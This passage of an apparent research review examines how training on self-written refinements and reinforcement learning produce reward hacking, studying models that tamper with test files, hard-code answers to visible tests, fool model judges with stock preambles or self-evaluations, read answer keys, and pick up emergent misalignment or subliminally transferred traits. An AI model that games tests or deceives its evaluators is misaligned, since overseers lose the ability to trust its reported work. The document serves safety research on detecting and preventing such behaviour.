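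After two rounds, the share of answers that the judge accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded matches with the known answer instead, the acceptance rate was not inflated in this way, and accuracy rose by about 3 points. The false answers were neatly laid out and shorter on average than before, with no padding of impressive phrases, but their arithmetic was wrong.

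If a is the model's accuracy, F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and M the share of right answers that it rejects, the judge overstates accuracy by

(1 − a)F − aM.

This can't be more than 1 − a, so a model that is usually right has little room to mislead its judge. Zhou had kept accuracy low on purpose by not letting the model reason before it answered. When the model could reason, accuracy started at 76% or more and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points.

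Selection can widen the gap between an evaluator's judgments and true quality, even without training. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, then judge them. With one candidate per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 points above the share that passed hidden tests. With the judge's top-rated program of 16, it was 59 points above, while the share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%. ILF relies on the same kind of selection when its evaluator is a model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that true quality can rise and then fall as the number of candidates grows, especially if the reward model was trained on few comparisons or on mislabelled ones.

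A written rubric makes a judge's criteria explicit, but a model can still exploit the judge. As *RubricArmor* (2026) explains, an answer loses no points for breaking a requirement that the rubric omits, and it can satisfy a vague criterion without meeting the intended standard. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a case in which models fooled the model grading them against a rubric by writing long evaluations of their own answers.

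Revision loops have also exploited a judge's preference for certain words. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program that repeatedly revised a system's prompt eventually made the system open every explanation with a stock preamble full of terms the judge favored. Wahi reports that a change of this sort raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% without making the system more precise at identifying defects.

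### Hacks that pass the filter

ILF and similar methods keep only the outputs that pass the evaluator, but a few of those may be exploits. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a few such outputs can harm a model. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target by completing a short program. It can edit both the program and its test file, so it can pass either by solving the problem or by tampering with the tests. A separate check, which is never used in training, shows whether the arithmetic is right.

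OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating, which o4-mini sometimes did when it couldn't find a real solution. The researchers ran SFT on the solutions they kept and then trained the models further with reinforcement learning.

Right after SFT, the models almost never cheated on this task, so an inspection at that stage would have found little wrong. Reinforcement learning then brought the behaviour out, to a degree that depended on the model. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not learned to cheat when trained with reinforcement learning alone, ended up cheating in 96% of cases. Llama 3.1-8B hardly cheated, and some smaller models did so less than 20% of the time.

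The cheating also spread to ordinary programming exercises. Among Qwen2.5's programs that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. These programs cheated in a different way, by hard-coding answers to the visible tests, which suggests that the models had learned something more general than one trick.

In this experiment, a stronger model wrote the solutions from scratch rather than refining earlier ones. But many refinement methods use the same filter, and a model revising a failed solution to pass the same test is probably at least as likely to cheat.

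Even a perfect filter may not stop a model from learning to exploit its evaluator. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, an experiment published on the forum LessWrong, GPT-4o-mini wrote programs for exercises in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by including a special case for the wrong one. A system prompt urged the model to pass the tests anyway, and it wrote such a special case 28% of the time. The researchers discarded those programs, checked the remaining data by hand, and fine-tuned the model on 146 honest solutions without the system prompt.

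On new exercises of the same kind, the model cheated more often than it had before training. When the researchers left the system prompt in place during training, it cheated less. The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each program. It mentioned the tests in half of these texts and stated an intention to pass them in 32%, so it learned to think about passing tests even when nobody had asked it to. GPT-4o also cheated more after training on the same data. GPT-4.1 had cheated often before training and cheated less afterwards, but still more than it did after training with the system prompt left in.

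The result comes from one kind of coding task, and the researchers did not check their explanation in the obvious way, by training on the programs without the reasoning. It is still relevant to refinements because a reviser also works from a prompt that the trained model won't see. If the feedback is a list of failed tests and the training target includes the reviser's reasoning, the model may learn to focus on tests even if none of the programs exploits them. Chen and colleagues trained on the programs alone, which probably reduces this risk.

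### Broader misbehaviour

A model that learns to cheat at one task may start to misbehave in other ways. Khalifa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which Claude models that had learned to hack coding tasks went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage code for safety research.

The effect varies by model. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) fine-tuned three open models on examples of reward hacking, then asked them open questions on other subjects with an instruction to hack in the system prompt. Qwen3.6 gave misaligned answers 30.4% of the time, up from 12.0% before the fine-tuning. Gemma 4's rate rose only from 11.8% to 12.7%, and OLMo 3.1's stayed at zero.

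Misbehaviour of this kind can also be hard to find. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. On standard test questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. The figure rose to 22.3% when a system prompt told it to format the answers as Python strings, as in the code it had trained on. Further training on 10,000 harmless examples did not remove the problem in models first trained on insecure code alone. A set of refinements with a few exploits is a similar mixture, although insecure code isn't reward hacking. A clean result on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that the exploits did no harm.

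### Separate judges

The essay study supports giving the judge a separate context, but switching to a different judge model helps less than one might hope. Zhou had other judges rescore the wrong answers that the 4-billion-parameter model gave before and after training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
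| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| All three families must agree | 44% | 55% |

The other judges all accepted more wrong answers after the training, even though none of them had taken part in it. They apparently rely on similar signs that an answer is correct. Using the three-family panel as the training reward raised the panel's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%.

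When the 4-billion-parameter model had to write down its own answer before judging the other one, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when told to recompute the answer and reject it if uncertain. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its error rate is limited by its own ability to solve the problem. A judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer also remained reliable when used as a training reward, accepting none of about 380 wrong answers.

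This remedy requires a capable judge that can compare the answer with its own. On programming problems, it reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 38 to 23 points but slightly increased it for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Essays and summaries have no single correct answer, so the judge has nothing to match them against. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) instead trains a second model to argue about whether an answer is correct before the judge decides.

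A second judge can still help detect hacking. Every 20 steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from a different model family, and treats a growing gap as a sign of hacking. A constant bias in either judge doesn't affect this measure, but Zhou's results suggest that it will miss mistakes that both judges come to accept.

### Hidden tests

Tests hidden from the reviser provide the outside information that a judge lacks. Zhou's control with known answers and the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues both support using them. When Khalifa and colleagues used the separate arithmetic check to remove every cheating solution before SFT, Qwen2.5 hardly cheated during the later reinforcement learning. It also solved about 78% of the problems without cheating, the best result of any remedy they tried. They had to run the check only once, on a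 fixed dataset.

Penalising tampering during reinforcement learning was the next best option. Honest performance recovered, and with stronger penalties, cheating on ordinary programming exercises fell from 38% to 15%.

A failed hidden test doesn't prove that a program cheats, because the program may just contain a bug. This hardly matters for filtering, since neither kind of program belongs in the training set. Keeping the tests hidden is a more serious problem. A reviser that sees a test's error messages can fit its next version to that test, so trainers need separate tests for feedback and selection. They must also prevent the system from accessing the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that across six test suites, systems that found the answer key scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

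Other filters may help where no complete set of tests exists. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) uses the gradients each answer produces to detect hacks before SFT. Of the answers this filter kept, 88% passed a separate set of tests, compared with 71% for a rival filter. The resulting model recovered much of its honest performance but still performed worse than one trained without a loophole.

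### Human spot checks

People can catch exploits that an automatic judge misses. In the experiment with perfect labels, one of the researchers read the filtered set of about 150 programs and found two or three cheating ones that the judge had passed. That is between 1% and 2%, similar to the share that caused so much trouble in *Countdown-Code*.

Finding out that a dataset contains exploits is much easier than removing them all. If 1.2% of the examples are exploits, a random sample of n examples contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.988ⁿ, which is 70% for 100 examples and 95% for 250. But checking 250 examples from a set of 15,599 would remove only about three of the roughly 187 exploits. Such a check is mainly useful for showing that the evaluator needs repair.

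Adding a small amount of reliable information to the training itself may also help. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a model based on an evaluator's answers to questions such as whether a solution was correct. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator approved. Giving the evaluator the true answer for 1% of prompts prevented the collapse. Those answers came from a dataset. Human checks would be slower and less reliable, particularly if the model learns to mislead people too.

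### Changing the prompt

Recontextualization means generating an answer under one prompt and training on it under another. The experiment with perfect labels did this in a harmful way, by encouraging cheating during generation and removing that encouragement for training. In the remedy Africa and Holmes describe, the model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them under one that permits it.

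A related method, inoculation prompting, leaves the bad answers in the data and changes only the training prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) added a request for code that works only on the visible tests. The model then learns to associate cheating with that request instead of with normal behaviour. The paper found that the method reduced unwanted behaviour in four settings without much loss of ability. Anthropic has used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Africa and Holmes.

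In their own tests on MBPP, the collection of exercises that Chen and colleagues used, Qwen3.6 hard-coded its answers to 96.3% of new exercises after training on hard-coded solutions. With an inoculation prompt and some clean examples in the training data, the figure was 4.9%. But when a user typed the inoculation prompt or something close to it, the model hard-coded 75.6% of its answers, so the training had hidden the behaviour without removing it. Replacing the English prompt with a new token that users can't type reduced this to 29.7%, slightly below the rate before any training.

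Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts with a similar form can also bring hidden misbehaviour back, even if they have the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller when the model had trained on its own outputs, which is mildly encouraging for self-written refinements.

Evidence from reinforcement learning is less favourable to inoculation prompting. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that it suppressed hacking only partially and inconsistently on coding tasks. In *Countdown-Code*, inoculation prompting nearly eliminated cheating once the researchers removed the prompt, but the model solved fewer problems honestly than it did with clean data or penalties.

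Forbidding the behaviour is not a reliable alternative. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models sometimes hacked games even when the prompt explicitly forbade it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation. The model still learned to hack when later reinforcement learning rewarded hacking in coding tasks. Continuing to reward it for following the rules during that stage didn't reduce the hacking, and automatic monitors caught a smaller share of its hacks than of hacks by a model that had never learned the rules.

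## How self-written training data changes faults a model already has

A model may already flatter users or cheat on tests before it revises anything, and its revisions may then carry the same fault. Training on those revisions could strengthen or weaken the fault, even without an evaluator to exploit. This differs from a model learning to cheat its evaluator, which is a new fault picked up during training.

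The most direct evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, where Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, gave models a fault on purpose and then trained them on their own answers. Each run had three steps:

1. Fine-tune an open model on examples of one fault, then measure how often the fault appears.
2. Have the faulty model answer fresh prompts, 500 of them in the paper's worked example.
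3. Fine-tune the faulty model on those answers and measure the fault again.

The four faults were reward hacking, broad misalignment, sycophancy and reliance on a false cue. For reward hacking, the models learned tricks such as hard-coding the answers to tests. For broad misalignment, they learned to give risky financial advice and were then tested with open-ended questions on other subjects. For sycophancy, they saw about 20 examples of confirming a user's correct arithmetic and were then tested on how often they also confirmed wrong arithmetic. For the false cue, they learned to rate restaurant reviews as positive if the reviews mentioned the ambiance.

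Africa and Mani compared seven methods, five of which produce new answers for step 3. In one of these five, self-refinement, the model writes a draft, always choosing the most probable token. It then receives the question and the draft, with a request to review the draft carefully and provide an improved final version. It samples one revision, which becomes the training target. The method uses no outside feedback or filter, and the model doesn't write a critique, so any judgement of the draft is implicit in the revision.

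The other two methods train the model to respond to a prompt that contains a misleading cue as it would if the cue were absent. One trains the model's output probabilities to match with and without the cue, and the other does the same for its internal activations.

### What changed

The table shows the average change in each fault, in percentage points, for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Plain self-training uses the model's most probable answer without revising it. In the last column, an outside reward model picks the best of several answers.

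| Fault | Rate before | Plain self-training | Self-refinement | Reward-model selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76% | −7.1 | −11.6 | −6.2 |
| Broad misalignment | 18% | −0.8 | −5.3 | −0.5 |
| False cue | 40% | +1.2 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Sycophancy | 78% | −0.7 | +7.8 | +1.5 |

Self-refinement tended to reduce reward hacking and broad misalignment but increase sycophancy. Plain self-training left sycophancy almost unchanged, which suggests that the revision caused the increase. However, results varied widely between runs, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant on matched models. The revisions also involved random sampling, which plain self-training did not.

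Because of this variation, Africa and Mani mainly report how often each fault decreased. They made 28 comparisons (seven methods for each of four faults), so a result needs a p-value below 0.0018 to remain significant after their correction for multiple tests. None of self-refinement's effects meets this threshold. The p-values are 0.006 for broad misalignment and for sycophancy, and 0.019 for reward hacking.

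Five of the six surviving results come from the two cue-based methods. Models trained with those methods scored 28% and 26% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, compared with about 52% for the other methods. They may have stopped cheating partly because they could no longer do much. The sixth comes from training on the most confident of three answers, but sycophancy fell in only 4 of 27 runs with that method.

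Across all seven methods combined, sycophancy fell in 25% of runs, reward hacking in 63% and broad misalignment in 72%, all significantly different from 50%. But the reward hacking result depends on the cue-based methods. Without them, reward hacking fell in 72 of 135 runs (53%), which is consistent with chance, while broad misalignment still fell in 64% of runs and sycophancy in 25%.

The sycophancy result has a different weakness, which is that one base model accounts for nearly all of the average increase. Averaged over the five methods that produce new answers, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. The average rise over all five models of up to 20 billion parameters was 4.1 points, so the other three must have averaged a rise of about 0.3. The count of runs depends less on that base model, but it includes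 runs with no change among those in which sycophancy failed to fall. Some models probably started close to 100% and had little room to change.

Africa and Mani conclude that instruction tuning and RLHF protect against the increase, which is plausible but based on one pair of models. Most chatbots have had this training, so the warning about sycophancy applies most clearly to developers who start from a base model.

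The results for models with 70 billion parameters are even less certain. Reward hacking rose in all ten of its runs, by an average of 23.0 points, and broad misalignment fell in all ten of its runs, by an average of 22.2 points. But each set of ten runs involved only two models, each trained with a single random seed. Even so, the results show that findings from small models may not carry over to large ones.

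Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The text reports that self-refinement reduced reward hacking in 74% of runs, by an average of 9.9 points, while a figure caption and two tables give 80% and 11.6 points. The lower numbers appear to include two runs with the 70-billion-parameter models. The paper also reports 602 runs in total, but its final tables add up to 682, apparently because the total of 602 counts only 80 of the 160 runs with the cue-based methods.

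### Selection or a shift in the training text

Africa and Mani prove a simple result about choosing answers by score. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s shows the fault. If a trainer samples k answers independently and keeps the one with the highest score, the probability that it shows the fault is

E[η(max(S₁, …, Sₖ))],

where S₁ to Sₖ are the scores. The highest of several scores tends to be higher than a single score. If η rises with the score, selection therefore makes the fault more common in the training data, and sampling more answers makes it more common still. If η falls with the score, selection has the opposite effect.

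For example, suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an answer with score s has probability η(s) = 0.4 + 0.2s of showing the fault. A single answer then shows the fault 50% of the time, the best of 3 shows it 55% of the time, and the best of 16 shows it 59% of the time. The same reasoning applies when an evaluator in ILF picks the best of five refinements, although refinements of one draft are not fully independent.

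In the experiments, η usually varied by less than 10 points between the lowest and highest scores, so selection could change the share of faulty answers in the training data by at most 10 points. Yet one method reduced reward hacking by an average of 27.7 points. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B without selection, training on a single answer per prompt reduced reward hacking about as much as choosing among several, and sometimes more.

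Africa and Mani therefore favour another explanation, that the whole distribution of training text differs from the model's usual output. They express this shift as

E[KL(Q(· | x), P(· | x))],

where P is the faulty model's distribution over answers to a prompt x, Q is the distribution of the new training answers and E is the average over prompts. Q can differ from P without any selection, because a revision or a most-probable answer is not a typical sample from the model.

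They reach this explanation largely by elimination, and acknowledge that a full causal account is still missing. The proposition also covers only the training data, and fine-tuning could magnify a small difference in that data. A flat η therefore makes selection a less likely cause but doesn't rule it out.

One supporting experiment is hard to interpret. Reward hacking fell by 39.0 points instead of 19.5 when half of the training answers were replaced with answers from another 8-billion-parameter model, and by 2.4 points instead of 24.9 when the replacements came from a 70-billion-parameter model. But the paper gives a starting reward-hacking rate of 22.78% for this experiment, which can't fall by 39 points. Also, the 19.5- and 24.9-point reductions were both measured with no answers replaced, so differences of about 5 points may be noise.

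### Stable and brittle faults

Africa and Mani suggest that the effect of self-written training data on a fault depends on how stable the fault is. A stable fault takes much the same form when the prompt wording or sampling method changes, while a brittle one takes many forms or appears only under particular conditions.

Suppose a model cheats 60% of the time, using each of six tricks in 10% of its answers, and gives the same honest answer the other 40% of the time. The honest answer is its most probable one, so training on that answer reduces cheating. If the model instead flatters the user 60% of the time in nearly the same words, its most probable answer is flattering, and training on it increases flattery.

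To check this idea, the researchers compared training answers written by two models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. The KL divergence between the two models' answers was about ten times higher for reward hacking than for sycophancy. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied a lot. However, the sycophancy prompts were all similar arithmetic problems, unlike the reward-hacking prompts, so the prompts could explain much of the difference.

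Stability also can't explain everything, because plain self-training should then have increased sycophancy too. Asking a sycophantic model to improve its draft may also increase sycophancy, because the request doesn't indicate that the user's arithmetic is wrong, and the model may just make its agreement warmer or more detailed. A comment pointing out the mistake would provide that information, but the study did not test revisions with outside feedback.

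Consistency training can reduce sycophancy when a model's ordinary answers are sound. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* reports that several such methods reduced both sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Africa and Mani attribute their different results to their starting models, which were already sycophantic, so even the models' answers to prompts without a misleading cue often contained the fault.

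Repeated training on self-written data doesn't usually make a fault grow. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) started from models with a particular persona or belief and trained series of models, each on its predecessor's output. With SFT, the trait mostly faded or stayed the same, and the rare increases generally made the text less coherent. With DPO, the trait could grow reliably if the same model kept training to prefer its own outputs, but not if each round started again from the original model. A developer who repeatedly trains on pairs of drafts and refinements may therefore have more reason to worry than one who uses SFT.

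### Traits that pass through harmless text

A fault can also pass from the model that writes training data (the teacher) to the model that trains on it (the student), even when the text appears unrelated to the fault. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. In their best-known experiment, a teacher told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The student, a copy of the original model, became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal after training on those numbers.

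Like the teacher's prompt, a reviser's prompt may contain instructions that the trained model never receives. With self-feedback, the reviser and the trained model are also the same model, which is when transfer works best.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested paraphrasing, a task fairly close to revision. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a particular animal, had it paraphrase unrelated sentences, and used another model to discard unfaithful paraphrases. When the animal was the dolphin, a student model trained on the paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than one trained on paraphrases from a teacher model given no preference. The effect was almost as large, at 18.1 points, when the sentences were critical of dolphins. But transfer was strong for only two of the five animals tested.

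The same thing can happen with safety training. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, altered a Qwen2.5 model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, then had it answer only harmless questions. With the strongest alteration, this teacher model complied with 92% of harmful test requests. A student trained on its harmless answers complied with 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the unaltered model. Llama 2 was more resistant. Its student complied with only 5% of harmful requests when the teacher complied with 45%, but with 33% when the teacher complied with 97%.

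One explanation is that the teacher's prompt acts like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activations. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that students learned a vector similar to the teacher's, and that removing it eliminated more than half of the acquired preference. The same vector affects the numbers the teacher writes and its opinions about animals, so learning to imitate those numbers can also change the student's opinions. Different models represent concepts differently, which would explain why transfer between them is weaker.

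Researchers disagree about how often this happens in ordinary training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training only small matrices added to the original weights, but not when they trained all the weights. The effect also usually weakened or vanished when the system prompt differed between training and testing. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with LoRA, but they treat that as a clue to the mechanism. The problem is still relevant because many developers use LoRA.

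### Checking the model after training

Inspecting the training data can miss these changes. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a language model checked 1,200 already filtered records of an agent's work and removed only one. The unsafe habit was no weaker in the student models, at 41.8% compared with 35.5% without the check, although results varied greatly between runs. Anthropic researchers also reported in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

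Developers therefore need to test the model itself before and after training, and to check for other faults besides the one they expect. Africa and Mani found that average scores on StrongREJECT, which measures compliance with harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.003 to 0.113. Scores rose in 489 of 494 runs, including many in which the original fault had become less common. (One passage in the paper treats higher scores as safer, but on this test they are worse.) *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that student models often acquire related traits along with the teacher's own.

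The tests also need enough prompts. A developer would need roughly 360 independent answers before training and another 360 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sycophancy from 78% to 86%, which is about the size of self-refinement's average effect.

Tests should also cover several system prompts, including the one used in training. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls through ten generations of models, each trained only on numbers written by the one before. The last generation mentioned owls in 21.1% of its answers with the usual system prompt. It never mentioned them without that prompt, but its activations were shifted in the same direction as those of the original models with the owl preference. Adding the last generation's shift to the untrained model's activations made it mention owls in up to 18.9% of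 answers, even without the system prompt.

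## Is training on refinements safer than reinforcement learning?

In 2023 the researchers who developed ILF argued that it might be a safer alternative to RLHF. Their case has four premises:

1. Language states a wish more exactly than a comparison does, so the model has less room to misread it.
2. Feedback can supervise how the model works, so the model doesn't have to guess which behaviour earned approval.
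3. SFT produces a predictor of good answers, whereas reinforcement learning produces a maximiser of reward.
4. People can direct a model by judging its work, even on tasks they couldn't do themselves.

The team was cautious about the contrast between predictors and maximisers, claiming only that ILF could be a viable alternative to reinforcement learning if SFT is safer. Alignment researchers had long disagreed about whether it is. Later evidence supports the weaker claims that SFT on a fixed set of refinements optimises less strongly than reinforcement learning, and that people can check the refinements before training starts.

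### Whether the wish reaches the model

In the team's example, a player both reached the goal and ran to the right, and a single comment shows which of the two mattered.

However, the model is not given the comments during training, so it must learn from many refinements what makes them good. Most comments on the Reddit summaries were requests for missing information, so a model could learn from the refinements either to include important information or just to write longer summaries.

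The reviser can also misread the comment. If the comment is that a program should disregard negative numbers, the reviser might write one that rejects any list containing them. Scheurer and colleagues checked only whether a refinement incorporated the comment, but their selector still often chose refinements that missed the main complaint. A person can at least spot a misreading by comparing the comment with its refinement. Similar errors are much harder to spot in a reward model fitted to thousands of comparisons.

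Reinforcement learning can also use exact feedback. Ye and Benton used written judgements to train a reward model, and it was much harder to exploit than one trained only on scores. Exactness is a good argument for written feedback, but not for imitation in particular.

### Process and outcome

Training that judges only outcomes leaves the model to work out which actions led to approval. The ILF team warned that such a model might learn to flatter its users or, in an extreme case, hack into a data centre to raise its own reward. They classed ILF as process supervision because each refinement guides what the model learns in one update.

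That is an unusual meaning of "process". In both 2023 studies, the target was a finished summary or program, and the programming tests checked only the outcome. ILF could supervise the process in the ordinary sense if people commented on the steps of a model's reasoning and the trainers included the corrected steps in the target.

In one example from *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, but a faulty test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. In its reasoning, the model considered adding a special case to pass the test, but it wrote a correct program. The filter kept the example because the outcome was honest, so training reinforced the thought of cheating along with the correct program. In about 20% of the training texts, the model pointed out that a test was wrong.

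This result supports the idea behind the premise, that trainers should care how a model reached its answer. But the experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so imitation gave no protection. Filtering out suspicious reasoning might help, although a model could then learn to cheat without mentioning it.

### Imitation is also optimisation

Suppose a model samples its own answers to a prompt and an evaluator accepts some of them. Let R be 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for any other. The acceptance rate is p = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y), and reinforcement learning follows its gradient, ∇p. SFT on the accepted answers follows

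Σ [π(y | x) R(x, y)/p] ∇ log π(y | x) = ∇p/p,

because π ∇ log π = ∇π. Both methods therefore move the weights in the same direction. Adhinarta and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the training answers merely favour accepted ones instead of excluding all others.

If the evaluator has flaws, p, the probability that it accepts an answer, is the probability of a correct answer plus the probability of an exploit, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* sets out. The reward depends only on this total, so neither training on refinements nor reinforcement learning favors correct answers over exploits that the evaluator accepts.

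The equality holds only for a single prompt, at the first update, and for answers the model samples itself. Refinements come from a reviser, so SFT on them also teaches the model the reviser's habits. After the first update, reinforcement learning samples new answers from the changed model, while SFT keeps training on the old ones.

Keeping the old answers limits how far SFT can go. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that SFT on selected answers raises a lower bound on the expected reward. If q is the distribution that produced the answers, then

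Σ q · (π/q) · R ≥ Σ q · R · (1 + log(π/q)),

because a positive number u is never smaller than 1 + log u. The left side is the expected reward. On the right, training can change only the term containing log π, which is the SFT objective. The two sides are equal while the model still matches q. If training makes an accepted answer ten times as likely as it was under q, the left side counts this as 10 and the right side as only 3.3, so SFT gains less and less by concentrating on one answer.

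*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) concludes that training only on successes keeps the model close to the distribution that produced them, which limits its progress until the trainers collect new samples. This supports the reply that ILF is safe if trainers use few rounds, but it also means the model learns less.

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, measured the difference between the two methods by training Qwen3-4B-Base on counting problems with a single whole number as the answer. Both methods used the same 73 training problems and the same automatic check. The table shows accuracy on 300 new problems.

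| Training | Rounds of sampling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 67.3% |
| SFT on correct answers | 1 | 66.9% |
| SFT on correct answers, repeated | 3 | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 300 | 77.8% |

Three rounds of SFT closed about 30% of the gap between one round and GRPO. Poor tuning of SFT is unlikely to explain the rest, because Chaudhry made 27 trial runs to tune SFT and none to tune GRPO. GRPO sampled more answers in this comparison, but it also led by 8.4 and 9.2 points on two other problem sets where both methods sampled the same number.

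The check had no deliberate loophole, so these figures measure the strength of optimisation rather than reward hacking, but they are still relevant to it. The untrained model solved 98% of a sample of the test problems at least once in 64 attempts, and GRPO mainly made such occasional successes reliable. Presumably it could also make an occasional exploit reliable, and a single round of SFT would be less likely to do so.

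Refinements weaken this protection. McKee-Reid and colleagues observed that a reviser can find exploits that the model would hardly ever sample by itself. Choosing among candidates also adds optimisation before training begins. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes cases where using a flawed reward model to choose the best of several answers lowered true quality from the start.

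### A blurred distinction

A method's name doesn't reliably indicate how it optimises. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that GRPO effectively reduces to repeated SFT on filtered answers, partly because it gives every token in an answer the same reward. Hübotter and colleagues show that SDPO's update is a policy gradient, although the method looks like imitation. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) warns that the term "self-distillation" can obscure the policy gradient. It also points out that without an outside check, the self-teacher can reinforce plausible-looking tokens in an answer that is wrong overall.

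SDPO's policy gradient doesn't necessarily raise the evaluator's reward, because its advantages come from the self-teacher. Adhinarta and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the initial updates of SDPO and GRPO with the direction that would most improve results on new programming problems. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. For three models, GRPO's updates scored 0.12, 0.07 and 0.42, and SDPO's scored −0.17, 0.01 and 0.06.

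SDPO may therefore put less pressure on a model to exploit an evaluator, but only because the model follows the self-teacher's judgement instead, including its mistakes. The measure is also rough. In mathematics, OPSD with a reasoning teacher scored −0.16 on it for Qwen3-8B, yet training raised the model's accuracy without thinking mode from 19.3% to 33.1%.

Alex Turner, who mentored the experiment with perfect labels, argues that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make reward the model's goal either, even when the model earns a high reward, because reward reinforces whatever computations led to it. If he is right, the two methods differ mainly in which habits they reinforce and how strongly.

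### Direct comparisons

Khalifa and colleagues provide the closest comparison on reward hacking. Of the eight models they trained with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to tamper with the test or the problem. Two of the other six ended up cheating more than 96% of the time when they went through SFT on data with a few cheating solutions before reinforcement learning.

The two kinds of training also led to different ways of cheating. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen cheating examples during SFT, replaced the check in the test file in almost every case. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number to match a sum it could work out. Apparently, SFT taught the 7B model a particular technique that reinforcement learning then made common.

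More cheating examples generally led to earlier and more frequent cheating. In a test with 2,000 training solutions, Qwen2.5-3B ended up cheating about 19% of the time when 5% of the solutions were cheating examples, and 45% to 52% of the time when 10% or 20% were. Llama 3.2-3B reached about 80% in all three cases, but more slowly with 5%.

These results are evidence against relying on imitation for safety. SFT looked safe when the researchers tested the model right afterwards, but it had prepared the model to cheat during reinforcement learning, which many developers use as the next stage. The results also show that judging outcomes is risky under either method, since the cheating solutions got into the SFT data by passing a filter that tested outcomes.

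Both methods can also cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault leads to misbehaviour in other areas. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found it after SFT on bad answers and after reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect ones, even though the reward was only a single number per answer. In the reinforcement learning experiments, models without safety training became more misaligned than models with it. The paper suggests that the starting model may matter more for reinforcement learning than for SFT, because reinforcement learning trains on text the model itself produces. The same could be true of training on self-written refinements.

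Reinforcement learning has generally done better in studies of generalisation. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), SFT on a 120-billion-parameter model's answers lowered the trained model's score on a mathematics test from 87.6% to 83.6%, while reinforcement learning with a 20-billion-parameter judge raised it to 89.6%. *Beyond SFT* (2025) compared the two as ways to train reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. SFT helped with one dataset but had little or negative effect with two others, and its safety gains often came with weaker reasoning. Reinforcement learning balanced safety and reasoning better.

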